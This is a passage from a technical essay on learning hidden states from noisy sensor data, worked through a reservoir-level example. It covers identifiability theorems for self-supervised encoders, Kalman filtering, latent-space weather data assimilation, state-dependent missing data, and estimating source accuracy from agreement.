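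The proof shows that a nonlinear function of the state always has a lower correlation than a linear one. For a single Gaussian variable, any function with finite variance is a sum of uncorrelated parts, the *Hermite polynomials*: a linear part s, a quadratic part s² − 1, a cubic part s³ − 3s, and so on. The expected next value of the quadratic part is

E[s′² − 1 | s] = ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1)

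The quadratic part therefore shrinks by a factor of ρ² at each step, while the linear part shrinks only by ρ. A part of degree d shrinks by ρᵈ, and parts of different degrees have no correlation across time. If a share w_d of a coordinate's variance is in degree d, the correlation between its successive values is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

The two sides are equal only if the coordinate is entirely linear. Products of different variables also count as higher-degree terms, so the argument extends to N variables. The total loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only when z = Qs. This rules out the spiral, which has the right spread but changes too fast.

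For example, suppose ρ = 0.9 and a coordinate's variance is 90% linear and 10% quadratic. Its correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891, so its loss is 0.218 instead of the minimum 0.200.

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect encoder. Let δ be the excess loss, and let ε measure how far the covariance of z is from its target. For some rotation Q,

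E‖z − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

The first D limits the nonlinear part, and the squared term limits how far the linear part is from a rotation. With ρ = 0.9 and the example's excess loss of δ = 0.018, D is 0.018/0.18 = 0.1, which equals the 10% of variance that was nonlinear. If ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 + 0.15² = 0.1225. For a single variable, the typical error is then at most 0.35 standard deviations, or 35 cm if the level has a standard deviation of one metre.

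The same excess loss matters much more when the state changes slowly. With ρ = 0.99, D rises to about 0.91 and the bound to 1.83. An encoder that always outputs zero has an error of only 1, so this bound is too loose to be useful.

### When the world is not Gaussian

In the converse theorem, Klindt and colleagues prove that, in the broader class of worlds with independent variables, stationarity and additive noise, the best encoder is always linear only if the state is Gaussian. Their argument uses the slowest-changing function of the state, which can be linear only if the slope of log p(s) is also linear. This makes log p(s) a downward parabola and p(s) a bell curve.

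For other distributions, the slowest function still either always rises or always falls as the state increases, but it may stretch some ranges and compress others. Suppose the level wanders randomly between empty and full and spends equal time at every height. If training fixes only the variance of z, the best single coordinate is a cosine curve that flattens at both ends, so z is least sensitive to the level when the reservoir is nearly empty or about to overflow. Filling the last tenth of the reservoir changes z about a sixth as much as filling the middle tenth.

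A Gaussian state alone isn't enough either. Klindt and colleagues give an example in which the state's distribution stays Gaussian, but the state flips sign at each step when it is within one standard deviation of the mean. Its slowest functions are not the Hermite polynomials, and the main theorem doesn't cover it. The linear rule for s′ is therefore a separate assumption, although it follows from the Gaussian one if the state changes continuously with noise of constant strength.

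The experiments match the theory where its assumptions hold. The standard score is R², the share of the true variables' variance that the best linear readout of z explains. With artificial Gaussian variables, R² stayed above 0.999 from 2 variables to 2,048. At 4,096 variables, it fell to 0.66 with batches of 256 examples but was 0.999 with batches of 1,024. The encoder's architecture matched the artificial mixing function, so these tests show that training can find the solution when the network can express it.

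A simulated robot arm with two joints was a harder test. When the team drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process and rendered them as images, R² reached 0.95. They then kept the arm and the rendering but took the movements from a control policy. With consecutive frames, a linear readout explained 71% of the variance in one joint angle and none in the other. At the best spacing between frames, it explained about 80% and 78%. These movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the non-Gaussian distribution. Reservoir operators also move the water towards a target, so their logs probably resemble the control-policy data more than the Gaussian-process data.

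### Separating a random signal from random nuisance

The LeJEPA theorem leaves out nuisance, which real sensors always have. Rain makes the water level itself partly unpredictable, and waves add unpredictable error to the readings. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, show how training can separate the two. It can do so because an unexpected 10 cm rise from rain is still there an hour later, while a 10 cm wave is gone.

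The *context*, c, is the set of hidden conditions that predict the present state. The encoder has access to it only through data such as earlier readings and pump commands. Nuisance is *private* if it is independent of the context once the present state is known. The training objective rewards accurate prediction of z from the observed context. To prevent collapse, it also rewards *entropy*, a measure of how spread out z is. If the state s and the learned prediction are both Gaussian with fixed covariances, and training reaches the best possible value of the objective, then s = Az + b for some matrix A and offset b.

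The proof compares two contexts, c₀ and c₁. At the optimum, z keeps everything that the context and the state have in common, so the two probability ratios match:

p(s | c₁)/p(s | c₀) = p(z | c₁)/p(z | c₀)

For a single state variable with mean μ₀ in the first context, mean μ₁ in the second and variance v in both, the logarithm of the left side is

((μ₁ − μ₀)s − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/2)/v

This is a linear function of s, and the right side is likewise a linear function of z. Each comparison therefore gives one linear equation relating s and z. Enough different contexts give enough equations to solve for every state variable.

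Mikulasch and Zenke tested this on a million artificial sequences with 15 nuisance variables and observations of 100 numbers each. The entropy of z has to be estimated from samples, and they compared four ways to estimate it. The table gives R² for the true state, averaged over five runs.

| Entropy estimator | 5 state variables | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
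| Nearest neighbors | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant of the covariance | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Stein gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The data met the theorem's conditions in every column, so the low scores come from training that didn't reach the optimum. Mikulasch and Zenke call reaching it their strongest assumption. In their experiments, however, recovery depended most on whether the context predicts every state variable.

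To test this, they kept four state variables at a correlation of 0.9 between steps and lowered the correlation of the fifth. With the nearest-neighbor estimator, R² for the fifth variable fell from 0.99 to 0.89 at a correlation of 0.5, to 0.50 at 0.2 and to 0.04 at 0.05. The log-determinant estimator, which had done very well in the first test, could not recover the variable at all at 0.5. R² for the other four stayed at about 0.99 or higher throughout. A state variable that the context doesn't predict at all, such as a gate failure that comes without warning, is indistinguishable from nuisance, even if it matters greatly to the operator.

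The privacy assumption also explains why different methods work better in different experiments. Joint-embedding training failed on the dot videos of Sobal and colleagues when each video had a fixed background, which is predictable and therefore not private. Mikulasch and Zenke trained models on videos of a simulated hopping robot in which the colors, lighting and camera position changed at random in every frame. Prediction in z recovered the robot's physical state, while models that also had to reconstruct the image did not. Their image decoder was simple, and they note that a more flexible one might do better.

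### Recovering single variables

After LeJEPA has recovered the state up to rotation, each coordinate of z may still mix the level and the temperature. No test on the distribution of z can separate them, because rotating an isotropic Gaussian leaves it unchanged. The DSReg method of Zheng and colleagues instead uses which observations depend on which coordinates.

Suppose only the level affects the five gauges and only the temperature affects a thermometer. Each instrument then depends on one hidden variable, for a total of six dependencies. After the 45-degree rotation, each of the six instruments depends on both coordinates, for a total of twelve. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers the original variables.

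A variable's *footprint* is the set of observations it affects. The main condition, *Structural Diversity*, is that no two variables have the same footprint, although one footprint may contain another. If the operator had no thermometer and both variables affected the same five gauges, there would be ten dependencies both before and after the rotation, so counting them could not separate the variables.

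DSReg freezes a trained encoder and uses local regressions to estimate how each observation changes with z. It then searches for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of these effects, which is easier to minimize than the number of nonzero effects. For encoders that Zheng and colleagues trained on rendered images, this rotation matched the best one they could find using the true variables as labels. When they made two variables affect exactly the same observations, DSReg recovered the plane the two variables span but could not separate them within it. All their data were simulated or rendered.

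The theorem also needs a second condition, *no-cancellation*, which rules out rotations that cancel a real dependency. Zheng and colleagues show that it usually holds when the dependencies are nonlinear, but instruments are often designed to be linear. Suppose each of the five gauges reads s₁ + 0.1s₂ because it is slightly sensitive to temperature. The water level then affects the five gauges, and the temperature affects the gauges and the thermometer, for a total of eleven dependencies. Rotating the coordinates so that the first is proportional to the gauge reading reduces the total to seven, because each gauge then depends only on that coordinate and the thermometer depends on both. The sparsest description therefore includes the gauges' shared error in the water level.

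### Which assumptions the data can test

The encoder with 10% quadratic variance has a loss of 0.218, but so does a perfect encoder in a world where ρ is 0.891, and ρ is usually unknown. An engineer can use the loss to rank runs on the same data, but not to tell whether the best run is right. The engineer can also check the distribution of z and of its successive pairs. The shape of the distribution is more informative than the loss here, because the quadratic part gives z a skewness of about 1.3, whereas a bell curve has none.

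Passing these checks doesn't show that the true state is Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues say no one can learn that from observations alone. Suppose the reservoir is V-shaped, so that the volume grows with the square of the level. If the volume follows the assumed Gaussian process, the encoder recovers the volume, and the level is a curved function of z. The data are the same whether the engineer calls the volume or the level the state.

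The number of hidden variables is easier to check. In Klindt and colleagues' tests with eight true variables, z varied along all of its dimensions when it had eight or fewer, but not when it had more. Engineers can also test some independence relations directly on the observations. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that an invertible measurement process preserves these relations. For example, if earlier readings improve a forecast even when the present reading is known, then either the present reading doesn't contain the full state or the state depends on more than its last value. Because this kind of test compares whole observations at different times, it cannot show that the level and the temperature are independent of each other. That would require separating them first.

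Another check is whether separately trained encoders agree. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) aligns two encoders with the best affine map and measures how well one predicts the other. LeWM, a LeJEPA-type world model, scored 99.5% on agreement but 0% on a test of its one-second forecasts, and it earned little reward on three control tasks. DreamerV3 scored only 43% on agreement but did well on all three tasks. Agreement shows that training gives a repeatable answer, but that answer can still be wrong, because two encoders trained on the same biased gauges would also agree.

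### What an adversary does to the assumptions

None of these theorems includes an adversary, but their conditions show where one could interfere. Some false data satisfy every condition. Suppose the average level is 40 metres and an intruder makes every gauge report only half of any departure from it, during both training and use, so that a level of 44 metres reads as 42. Training gives z a variance of 1 either way, so the encoder produces the same z as it would with accurate gauges. Recovery is still perfect up to an affine map, and checks on z can't reveal the tampering. The error appears only when someone converts z to metres using the gauges' own scale.

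An intruder can also remove the information needed to recover the true water level. If every gauge reports s + a, where s is the true level and a is a slow false drift, the data contain only the sum. When the drift is independent of the level and has the same variance, the best linear estimate explains half of the level's variance. A longer record doesn't improve this if the level and the drift follow the same statistical pattern over time. If one gauge remains accurate, the data contain enough information to separate the two variables, but they don't show which one is the water level.

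False signals that persist also break the privacy assumption. In the closest experiment, Mikulasch and Zenke made two of five nuisance variables predictable and gave z room for only the five state variables. The state had a correlation of 0.9 between steps. When the two nuisance variables had a correlation of 0.5, three of the four estimators still left them out of z. At 0.8, all four encoded them. For the three that had left them out at 0.5, R² for the true state fell to between 0.83 and 0.88, and R² for the false variables rose to between 0.29 and 0.39. The experiment did not include a nuisance more predictable than the state, which an intruder could produce by making the false signal change slowly.

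## Estimating the present state from noisy and incomplete data

Even if the trained decoder turns each z into the right water level and nobody is tampering with the gauges, the operator still has to estimate today's level from readings that are noisy and sometimes missing.

### Weighing a reading against a forecast

One approach is to search for a z that explains the readings well without being too improbable itself. For a single gauge with reading x, the program looks for the z with the lowest value of

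J(z) = (z − m)²/(2B) + (x − d(z))²/(2R)

The first term penalizes values of z that were improbable before the reading arrived, when the most likely value was m and the variance around it was B. The second term penalizes the difference between the actual reading and d(z), the reading the decoder gives for z. This term is divided by R, the variance of the gauge's noise, so a noisier gauge counts for less. If both errors are Gaussian, J(z) equals −log p(z | x) plus a constant, so the z with the lowest J is the most probable one given the reading.

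Suppose the forecast for today's level was 40.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, and z is the number of standard deviations the level lies above that forecast. Then m = 0, B = 1 and d(z) = 40 + 0.2z. The gauge reads 40.5 metres and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so R = 0.01.

| z | Level | Improbability term | Misfit term | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (forecast alone) | 40.0 m | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
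| 2 (lowest J) | 40.4 m | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 (gauge alone) | 40.5 m | 3.125 | 0 | 3.125 |

The best estimate is 40.4 metres. The denoiser gave the same answer for these numbers because Tweedie's formula applies the same weighting. If the gauge's noise were 0.2 metres, making its reading as uncertain as the forecast, the estimate would be 40.25 metres, halfway between the two.

When the decoder is linear, as it is here, there is a formula for the minimum:

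estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast), with K = P/(P + R)

The forecast's variance, P, is 0.04 square metres, so K is 0.8. The variance of the estimate is PR/(P + R) = 0.008, which gives a standard deviation of 9 cm, smaller than that of either the gauge or the forecast alone. If the decoder is nonlinear, the program usually has to search for the minimum by gradient descent. The search works like training, except that the network's parameters stay fixed and z changes.

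### One estimate or many

Suppose water starts to spill at 40.5 metres and the best estimate of the level is 40.4 metres. With a standard deviation of 9 cm, there is still a 13% chance that the level is already above 40.5 metres. An operator can estimate this probability by drawing many samples from the posterior and finding the fraction that exceed the limit.

Samples are even more useful when the posterior has two peaks. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a sluice gate closed, which would put the level near 39 metres, and a 40% chance that it jammed, which would put the level near 41. The average is 39.8 metres, but the water is almost certainly not at that level. The most probable value, 39, doesn't reflect the chance that the gate jammed.

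Diffusion models are one way to draw such samples. A diffusion model is a denoiser that has learned to remove many different amounts of noise. To generate a new z, a program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, each of which follows the gradient ∇ log p(z) towards values that were common in training. To make the sample fit the readings too, the program adds a second gradient:

∇ log p(z | x) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(x | z)

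In the gauge example, once the noise is nearly gone, the two gradients on the right are −z and 10 − 4z. They cancel at z = 2, the best estimate found earlier. The randomness of the process scatters the samples around this value with a standard deviation of 0.45, or 9 cm of water.

While the sample is still noisy, computing the exact second gradient requires averaging over every clean z that could have produced it. Programs usually use the denoiser's single best guess instead, so the samples follow the posterior only approximately. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) uses a related technique, flow matching, in a learned latent space. The program decodes its current guess, compares it with the station readings and passes the correction back through the decoder. Fan, Nathaniel and colleagues write in *Accurate and Efficient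 Hybrid-Ensemble Atmospheric Data Assimilation in Latent Space* (2026) that generative methods have not yet shown a clear gain in accuracy over traditional ones and still require a lot of computation, though they were presenting a competing method.

### Predict and update

A forecast for the next hour can start from the estimate for this one. After the first reading, the estimate is 40.4 metres with a variance of 0.008. Suppose we expect inflow to raise the level by 0.3 metres over the next hour, and uncertainty about the rain adds 0.012 to the variance. The *predict* step then gives 40.7 metres with a variance of 0.020. The next reading is 40.6 metres, with the same noise variance as before, 0.010. In the *update* step, K is 0.020/0.030, or about 0.67, so the new estimate is 40.63 metres with a variance of 0.0067.

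Repeating these two steps is called *filtering*. This version, the Kalman filter, is exact if the rules are linear and the errors are Gaussian. Quellec lists the main alternatives for other cases, such as extended and unscented Kalman filters, which approximate nonlinear rules, and particle filters, which carry a set of samples forward.

If the gauge stops reporting, the program skips the update and keeps predicting. The estimate rightly becomes less certain over time. The variance grows by 0.012 every hour, so after six hours without a reading the standard deviation has risen from 8 to 28 cm.

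### Weather maps in a learned latent space

Weather services call this cycle *data assimilation*. Every few hours they combine the latest forecast with new observations to make a map of the present atmosphere, called the *analysis*. The next forecast starts from that map. A *reanalysis* does the same with decades of old observations. ERA5, the reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), supplied training data for all four weather systems discussed below.

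The main difficulty is size. A map with 69 variables on a grid of 256 by 128 points contains about 2.3 million numbers. The single variance B becomes a table of about five trillion entries that describes how the forecast error in each number varies with the error in every other. In *Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning in Latent Space*, Fan, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to compress the map to about 141,000 numbers. The forecast errors were nearly uncorrelated in this latent space, so they could keep one variance per coordinate and ignore the rest of the table.

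The decoder then has to supply the relations between places and variables. To test this, Fan and Fei's team raised the height of a pressure surface at one point over China and, separately, at one over Australia. The decoded maps showed winds circling the two points in opposite directions, as the Earth's rotation requires in opposite hemispheres. The team warns that training does not guarantee uncorrelated errors, so engineers would have to check for correlations in each new autoencoder.

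The main version fits readings from several times at once. The program decodes one z, runs a learned weather model forward from it and adds up the misfit at each time. This assumes that the weather model makes no errors. *Latent-space variational data assimilation in two-dimensional turbulence* (2025) also searches over z but runs the equations of fluid motion on the decoded flow, so the result satisfies those equations exactly.

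The team checked their real-data analyses against 300 surface observations and 16 weather balloons that they had held back. The analyses' errors, averaged over altitude, exceeded ERA5's by only 0.09 °C for temperature and 17 m²/s² for geopotential, which is less than two metres in the height of a pressure surface. ERA5 had an advantage because it had used far more observations, including the ones held back.

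HLOBA, a 2026 system from Fan, Nathaniel and colleagues, removes the search. A second network maps the observations directly to a z, and the program combines it with the forecast's z by applying the one-gauge formula to each coordinate separately. This takes about one second per set of observations, compared with more than 20 for the searches. On real observations, HLOBA's analysis errors were 14.9% lower than those of a traditional method that searches over full maps, and its five-day forecasts were 0.5% better. The team ran the traditional method themselves, using the same learned weather model rather than a weather service's own system. HLOBA was closer than ERA5 to the held-back readings for 34 of the 69 variables.

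The formula also gives each estimate a variance. In simulated tests, where the team knew the true errors, the correlation between the stated uncertainty and the actual error was 0.94 for monthly averages but only 0.42 at a single time. The stated uncertainty is therefore much better for identifying where errors are usually large than where they are large at a given moment.

### From raw observations to a forecast

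*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, Nature, 2025) presents Aardvark Weather, which makes forecasts with three neural networks. The first, an encoder, takes up to a day of readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons and produces a map of the present atmosphere. It does not use an earlier forecast, so there is no predict-and-update cycle. The second network moves the map forward a day at a time, and the third turns it into forecasts for individual stations. Aardvark uses about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems and makes a full forecast in about a second on four graphics processors.

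In tests on 2018, a year excluded from its training data, Aardvark's global forecasts matched or beat those of the main US model, GFS, at most lead times for every headline variable except geopotential. For most variables, they approached the accuracy of HRES, ECMWF's stronger model. Aardvark did relatively worse in the first few days and high in the atmosphere. At stations in the contiguous United States, its temperature forecasts matched those of the National Weather Service, which human forecasters help to prepare.

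The team also retrained the encoder without some of its data sources. Without satellites, the error in present surface temperature rose by 76%, and the error in geopotential at an altitude of about 12 km more than quadrupled. Without stations, ships and balloons, the error in surface temperature rose by only 8%, but the error in sea-level pressure rose by 85%.

These error figures measure the distance from ERA5, which was also the encoder's training target, so they don't include any ERA5 errors that the encoder has learned to copy. The station results are stronger evidence because they compare forecasts with actual measurements.

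Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned Aardvark into a system that produces 49 different forecasts by adding learned random noise to the encoder and randomly switching off parts of the forecasting network. The average of the 49 had 11% less error than the original single forecast. But when scored on the whole spread of outcomes, the 49 forecasts did 71% worse than ECMWF's set of forecasts at one day and 9% to 17% worse at ten days.

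The spread of the samples was about as large as the actual error for forecasts of one day or more, but only 60% as large for the present state. If the errors are Gaussian, a range for the present state that should contain the truth 95% of the time would contain it only about 76% of the time.

| System | What ERA5 supplied in training | What ERA5 supplied in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent assimilation (2025) | Data for the autoencoder and the weather model | Starting maps for the forecasts, and a check that rejects outlying readings |
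| HLOBA (2026) | Data for the autoencoder, the observation network and the weather model | The true state in simulations, and a check that rejects outlying readings |
| Aardvark (2025) | Targets for the encoder and the forecasting network | The standard for scoring global forecasts |
| Aardvark with 49 forecasts (2026) | The same targets | The same standard |

Once trained, Aardvark runs without ERA5 or any conventional forecast, but all four systems learned what the atmosphere looks like from a conventional reanalysis. This dependence can affect results even when the analysis is good. In the 2025 tests on real observations, some variables were accurate at first but got worse rapidly once the forecast began, which did not happen in simulations. Fan and colleagues suggest that the learned weather model, trained on ERA5, performed poorly on maps that differed from ERA5's.

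### When silence depends on the state

If a gauge loses its radio link at random, it misses floods and ordinary days at the same rate, so the remaining readings are still representative. This isn't true of a gauge that stops working because of a flood.

Suppose that, over 1,000 days, the water level is 40 metres on 900 normal days and 43 metres on 100 flood days, for an average of 40.3. The gauge records nothing on 5% of the normal days and 80% of the flood days. The record then contains 855 normal days and 20 flood days. Its average is 40.07 metres, and flood days make up 2.3% of it instead of 10%. A longer record with the same pattern of gaps would reduce random error but not this bias.

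Statisticians call data from the radio failure *missing completely at random* and data from the flood failure *missing not at random*. In an intermediate case, *missing at random*, the gaps depend only on recorded data. If the gauge fails in heavy rain and a separate rain gauge keeps working, the operator can remove the bias by comparing days with the same rainfall. This works only if, for a given rainfall, the water level has no effect on whether the gauge fails.

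In the flood example, the gauge was silent on 125 days, and 80 of them were flood days, so a silent gauge raises the probability of a flood from 10% to 64%. The water level on silent days averages 41.92 metres. A program that fills the gaps with the average recorded level, 40.07 metres, is on average 1.85 metres too low on the days when a warning matters most.

To learn what a missing reading implies about the water level, a network needs a record of which readings are missing and what the level was at those times. Aardvark's encoder receives the first kind of information through extra input channels that mark where observations are present or absent (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024, preprint of the Nature paper). ERA5 supplies a target for every place and time, including those without readings. By contrast, masked training that hides gauges at random teaches a network to ignore the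 fact that a reading is missing, because the hiding is unrelated to the water level.

Assimilation programs can create state-dependent gaps too. The 2025 latent system rejects readings that differ from ERA5 and the forecast by more than twice the typical 48-hour forecast error. This filters out faulty data from broken instruments, but can also remove accurate readings of unusual weather. If a reservoir program forecast a level of 40.0 metres and rejected readings more than 0.5 metres from its forecast, it would discard a correct reading of 41.5 and report 40.0.

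### Detail that no instrument measured

Where there are no readings, the misfit term has no effect, and the estimate depends on what was typical in training. Suppose a channel connects the two arms of the reservoir. In the training data, the level in each arm had a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the correlation between them was 0.99. Only the north arm still has a working gauge, which reads 1 metre above average. The program estimates that the south arm is 0.99 metres above average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 metres. If a landslide had blocked the channel, the south arm could be at a very different level, but neither the estimate nor its stated uncertainty would change.

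Methods differ in how they fill such gaps. An estimate that minimizes squared error averages over the possibilities, which blurs the map, as happens in Aardvark's forecasts at longer lead times. A sample from a diffusion model can be sharp everywhere, but a viewer can't tell by looking at it which details came from readings and which the model filled in. Comparing several samples helps, because the readings don't determine the details that change from one sample to the next. Agreement between samples is weaker evidence that the readings determine a detail, because it can also come from the learned distribution that the samples share. In the landslide example, nearly all the samples would show the two arms at almost the same level for this reason.

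The stated uncertainty may also barely change when important data are missing. Almeida and colleagues withheld the data from IASI, the satellite instrument with the most influence on their system. The encoder's contribution to the variance rose by 66% to 84% over the first four days, as it should have. But that contribution was only 13% of the total at one day and less later, so the total variance changed by no more than 4%, which would not have alerted a forecaster who looked only at the total.

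### Rare states

Like the denoiser, the bell-curve forecast from the first example pulls estimates of rare levels towards ordinary ones. It turns a correct flood reading of 41.5 metres into an estimate of 41.2.

A more realistic forecast removes most of this error. Suppose it gives a 99% probability to the same bell curve and 1% to a flood, in which the water level has a mean of 42 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The reading of 41.5 metres then makes a flood practically certain, and the estimate becomes 41.52 metres. Even a small flood probability is enough for this correction. But a network learns these probabilities from past records, which are missing many floods if the gauges failed during them.

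In tests of Aardvark, a single forecast was much less useful than a set of 49 for predicting unusual events. Almeida and colleagues measured how useful the forecasts were to someone deciding whether to act on them, on a scale where long-run averages score 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. For values in the highest or lowest tenth of the usual range, the single forecast scored 0.07 ten days ahead and the set scored 0.32. This is probably because a single forecast close to the average rarely crosses the threshold for action, while some of the 49 still do.

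### Quantities missing from the representation

A Kalman filter keeps a variance for the water level even when no gauge is reporting, because an engineer included the level as one of its variables. A learned representation might have no coordinate for something that its training data didn't show. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with a robot arm and two cooking tasks in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

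In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A safety program used a world model to decide when to lift. With an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, the program lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

A probe on the ordinary camera's representation correctly classified 87% of the images as safe or overheated, but the score was this high only because most images were safe. With the two classes weighted equally, the score was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The team estimated that the representation held about 22% of the information needed to tell whether the wax was too hot.

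In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper did so for only one.

Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy for each task. In the wax task, they trained the world model to reconstruct heat images from ordinary ones, then ran it without the heat camera. The model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. Its encoder still held little information about the current temperature, so the model had probably learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to tell how hot the wax was. A reservoir operator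 could try the same method by installing extra gauges only for the training period.

For the rice, the team used past spills to choose a stricter limit on the predicted risk. The camera-only robot then spilled from a full bottle in 14% of trials, the same rate as with the touch sensor. The stricter limit made up for the missing touch data, but it also blocked many safe movements. With empty bottles, the camera-only robot completed the tilt in 18% of trials, compared with 60% with the touch sensor.

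### Bias that the cycle absorbs

The predict-and-update cycle reduces random noise, but its estimate gradually takes on any constant bias in the readings. Suppose the gauge reads 20 cm too high, the first estimate is correct, and the hourly forecasts of change are right on average. With the variances used earlier, K settles at about 0.65. The average error is then 13 cm after one reading, 17.5 cm after two and 19 cm after three, and it approaches 20 cm with further readings. The reported standard deviation stays at 8 cm throughout, because its formula contains only the variances of the forecast and the noise.

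Tests with added noise don't detect this weakness. Fan and colleagues raised the noise in HLOBA's simulated observations and found that the errors of its observation network grew much less than those of the methods that search over z. But the added noise had a mean of zero, so the test didn't include bias.

A network can learn to correct a bias if its training targets don't share it. Allen and colleagues skipped the usual step of correcting each instrument because Aardvark's encoder can learn the corrections by comparing readings with ERA5. Any bias in ERA5 then passes into the encoder, and the corrections become outdated when an instrument drifts. Allen and colleagues suggest retraining regularly on the latest few months of data. For the reservoir, the new targets would have to come from an independent source, such as the tape measurement from the rim.

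## What redundant sources add, and when they fail together

An operator can find a gauge's error by comparing its reading with a tape measurement, but taking one every hour is impractical because someone has to climb down the dam. If several gauges make unrelated errors, the operator can instead estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree.

### Accuracy from agreement

The errors of redundant sources have to be *conditionally independent*, which means that once we know the state, knowing one source's error doesn't help us predict another's. Two gauges that are each wrong on 20% of days are then both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of days. If they share a faulty cable, both could be wrong on as many as 20%. The condition applies only to the errors, since the readings are correlated because the gauges measure the same water.

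We write "high" as +1 and "normal" as −1, both for the state s and for each source's report xᵢ. We assume the two states are equally common and each source is equally accurate in both. The *strength* of a source, aᵢ, is the average of the product xᵢs. This product is +1 when the report is correct and −1 when it is wrong, so a source that is right 80% of the time has a strength of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

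For any two sources, x₁x₂ = (x₁s)(x₂s), because s² = 1. With conditional independence, the average of this product equals the product of the two averages:

E[x₁x₂] = a₁a₂

The left side is the correlation between the sources, which is the share of days on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The operator can calculate it without knowing the true level.

Suppose the correlation is 0.48 between sources 1 and 2, 0.42 between sources 1 and 3, and 0.56 between sources 2 and 3. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves only a₁:

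a₁² = (0.48 × 0.42)/0.56 = 0.36

So a₁ is 0.6, a₂ is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 and a₃ is 0.42/0.6 = 0.7. The accuracies are (1 + aᵢ)/2, or 80%, 90% and 85%. With these accuracies, any two sources that agree outweigh the third, and the combined report is right 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the best source alone.

Two sources would not have been enough. A correlation of 0.48 could come from strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, or of 0.5 and 0.96.

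The square root also has a negative solution. Strengths of −0.6, −0.8 and −0.7 give the same three correlations and correspond to accuracies of 20%, 10% and 15%. A "high" reading would then mean "normal" more often than not. The agreement counts can't rule this out, so the operator has to assume that most sources are better than chance, or know that at least one of them is.

The estimates also need a long record. Over 100 days, a correlation of 0.48 typically varies by chance by about 0.09 in either direction. If the operator had measured 0.56 instead, the estimated accuracies would have been 82%, 93% and 82%.

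Three sources provide three equations for three unknowns, so none is left to test the independence assumption. A fourth source makes a test possible. If all four are independent, the correlation of sources 1 and 2 times that of sources 3 and 4 must equal the correlation of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4, since both products are a₁a₂a₃a₄. For four gauges that are each right 80% of the time, both products are 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13. If gauges 1 and 2 repeat a single feed, their correlation rises to 1, and the first product becomes 0.36 while the second stays at 0.13.

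That mismatch shows that some gauges share an error, but not which ones. The data also fit a world in which gauges 1 and 2 are always right, while gauges 3 and 4 are right 68% of the time and tend to be wrong together.

### Dawid–Skene and truth discovery

Real sources often make more of one kind of error than another. A gauge might recognize 95% of normal days but only 60% of high ones. Dawid and Skene published a method for this situation in 1979 and applied it to several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. For the reservoir, it works as follows:

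1. Guess the state on each day, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each source with these guesses to estimate how often it gives each report in each state. Also estimate how common each state is.
3. Use those estimates in Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability of each state for each day.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the guesses are probabilities, so each day counts as a fraction of a correct report for each source. Suppose that on one day, sources 1 and 3 above report "high" and source 2 reports "normal". The odds of a high level are 4 × 5.67/9, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 72%. In the next round, this day adds 0.72 of a correct report to the records of sources 1 and 3 and 0.28 to the record of source 2.

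This procedure is an example of *expectation–maximization*. Each round either raises the probability of the observed reports under the model or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Starting from a majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most sources are better than chance.

Shared errors can make a method that estimates accuracy from agreement trust one source completely. Suppose each of the five gauges is right 80% of the time, but gauges 1, 2 and 3 repeat one feed. These three always form a majority, so the first round estimates their accuracy at 100%. Each of the two independent gauges agrees with the feed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of days, so its estimated accuracy is 68%. Bayes' rule then returns the feed's report every day, and the estimates never change again.

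*Truth discovery* applies the same idea to conflicting claims, such as the dates of birth that different websites give for one person. A website is reliable if most of its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable websites make it. The calculation again alternates between estimating how reliable each website is and estimating which claims are true.

The step from reports to probabilities is already a very small neural network. With the ±1 coding and equal accuracy in both states, Bayes' rule becomes

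log-odds of "high" = prior log-odds + Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

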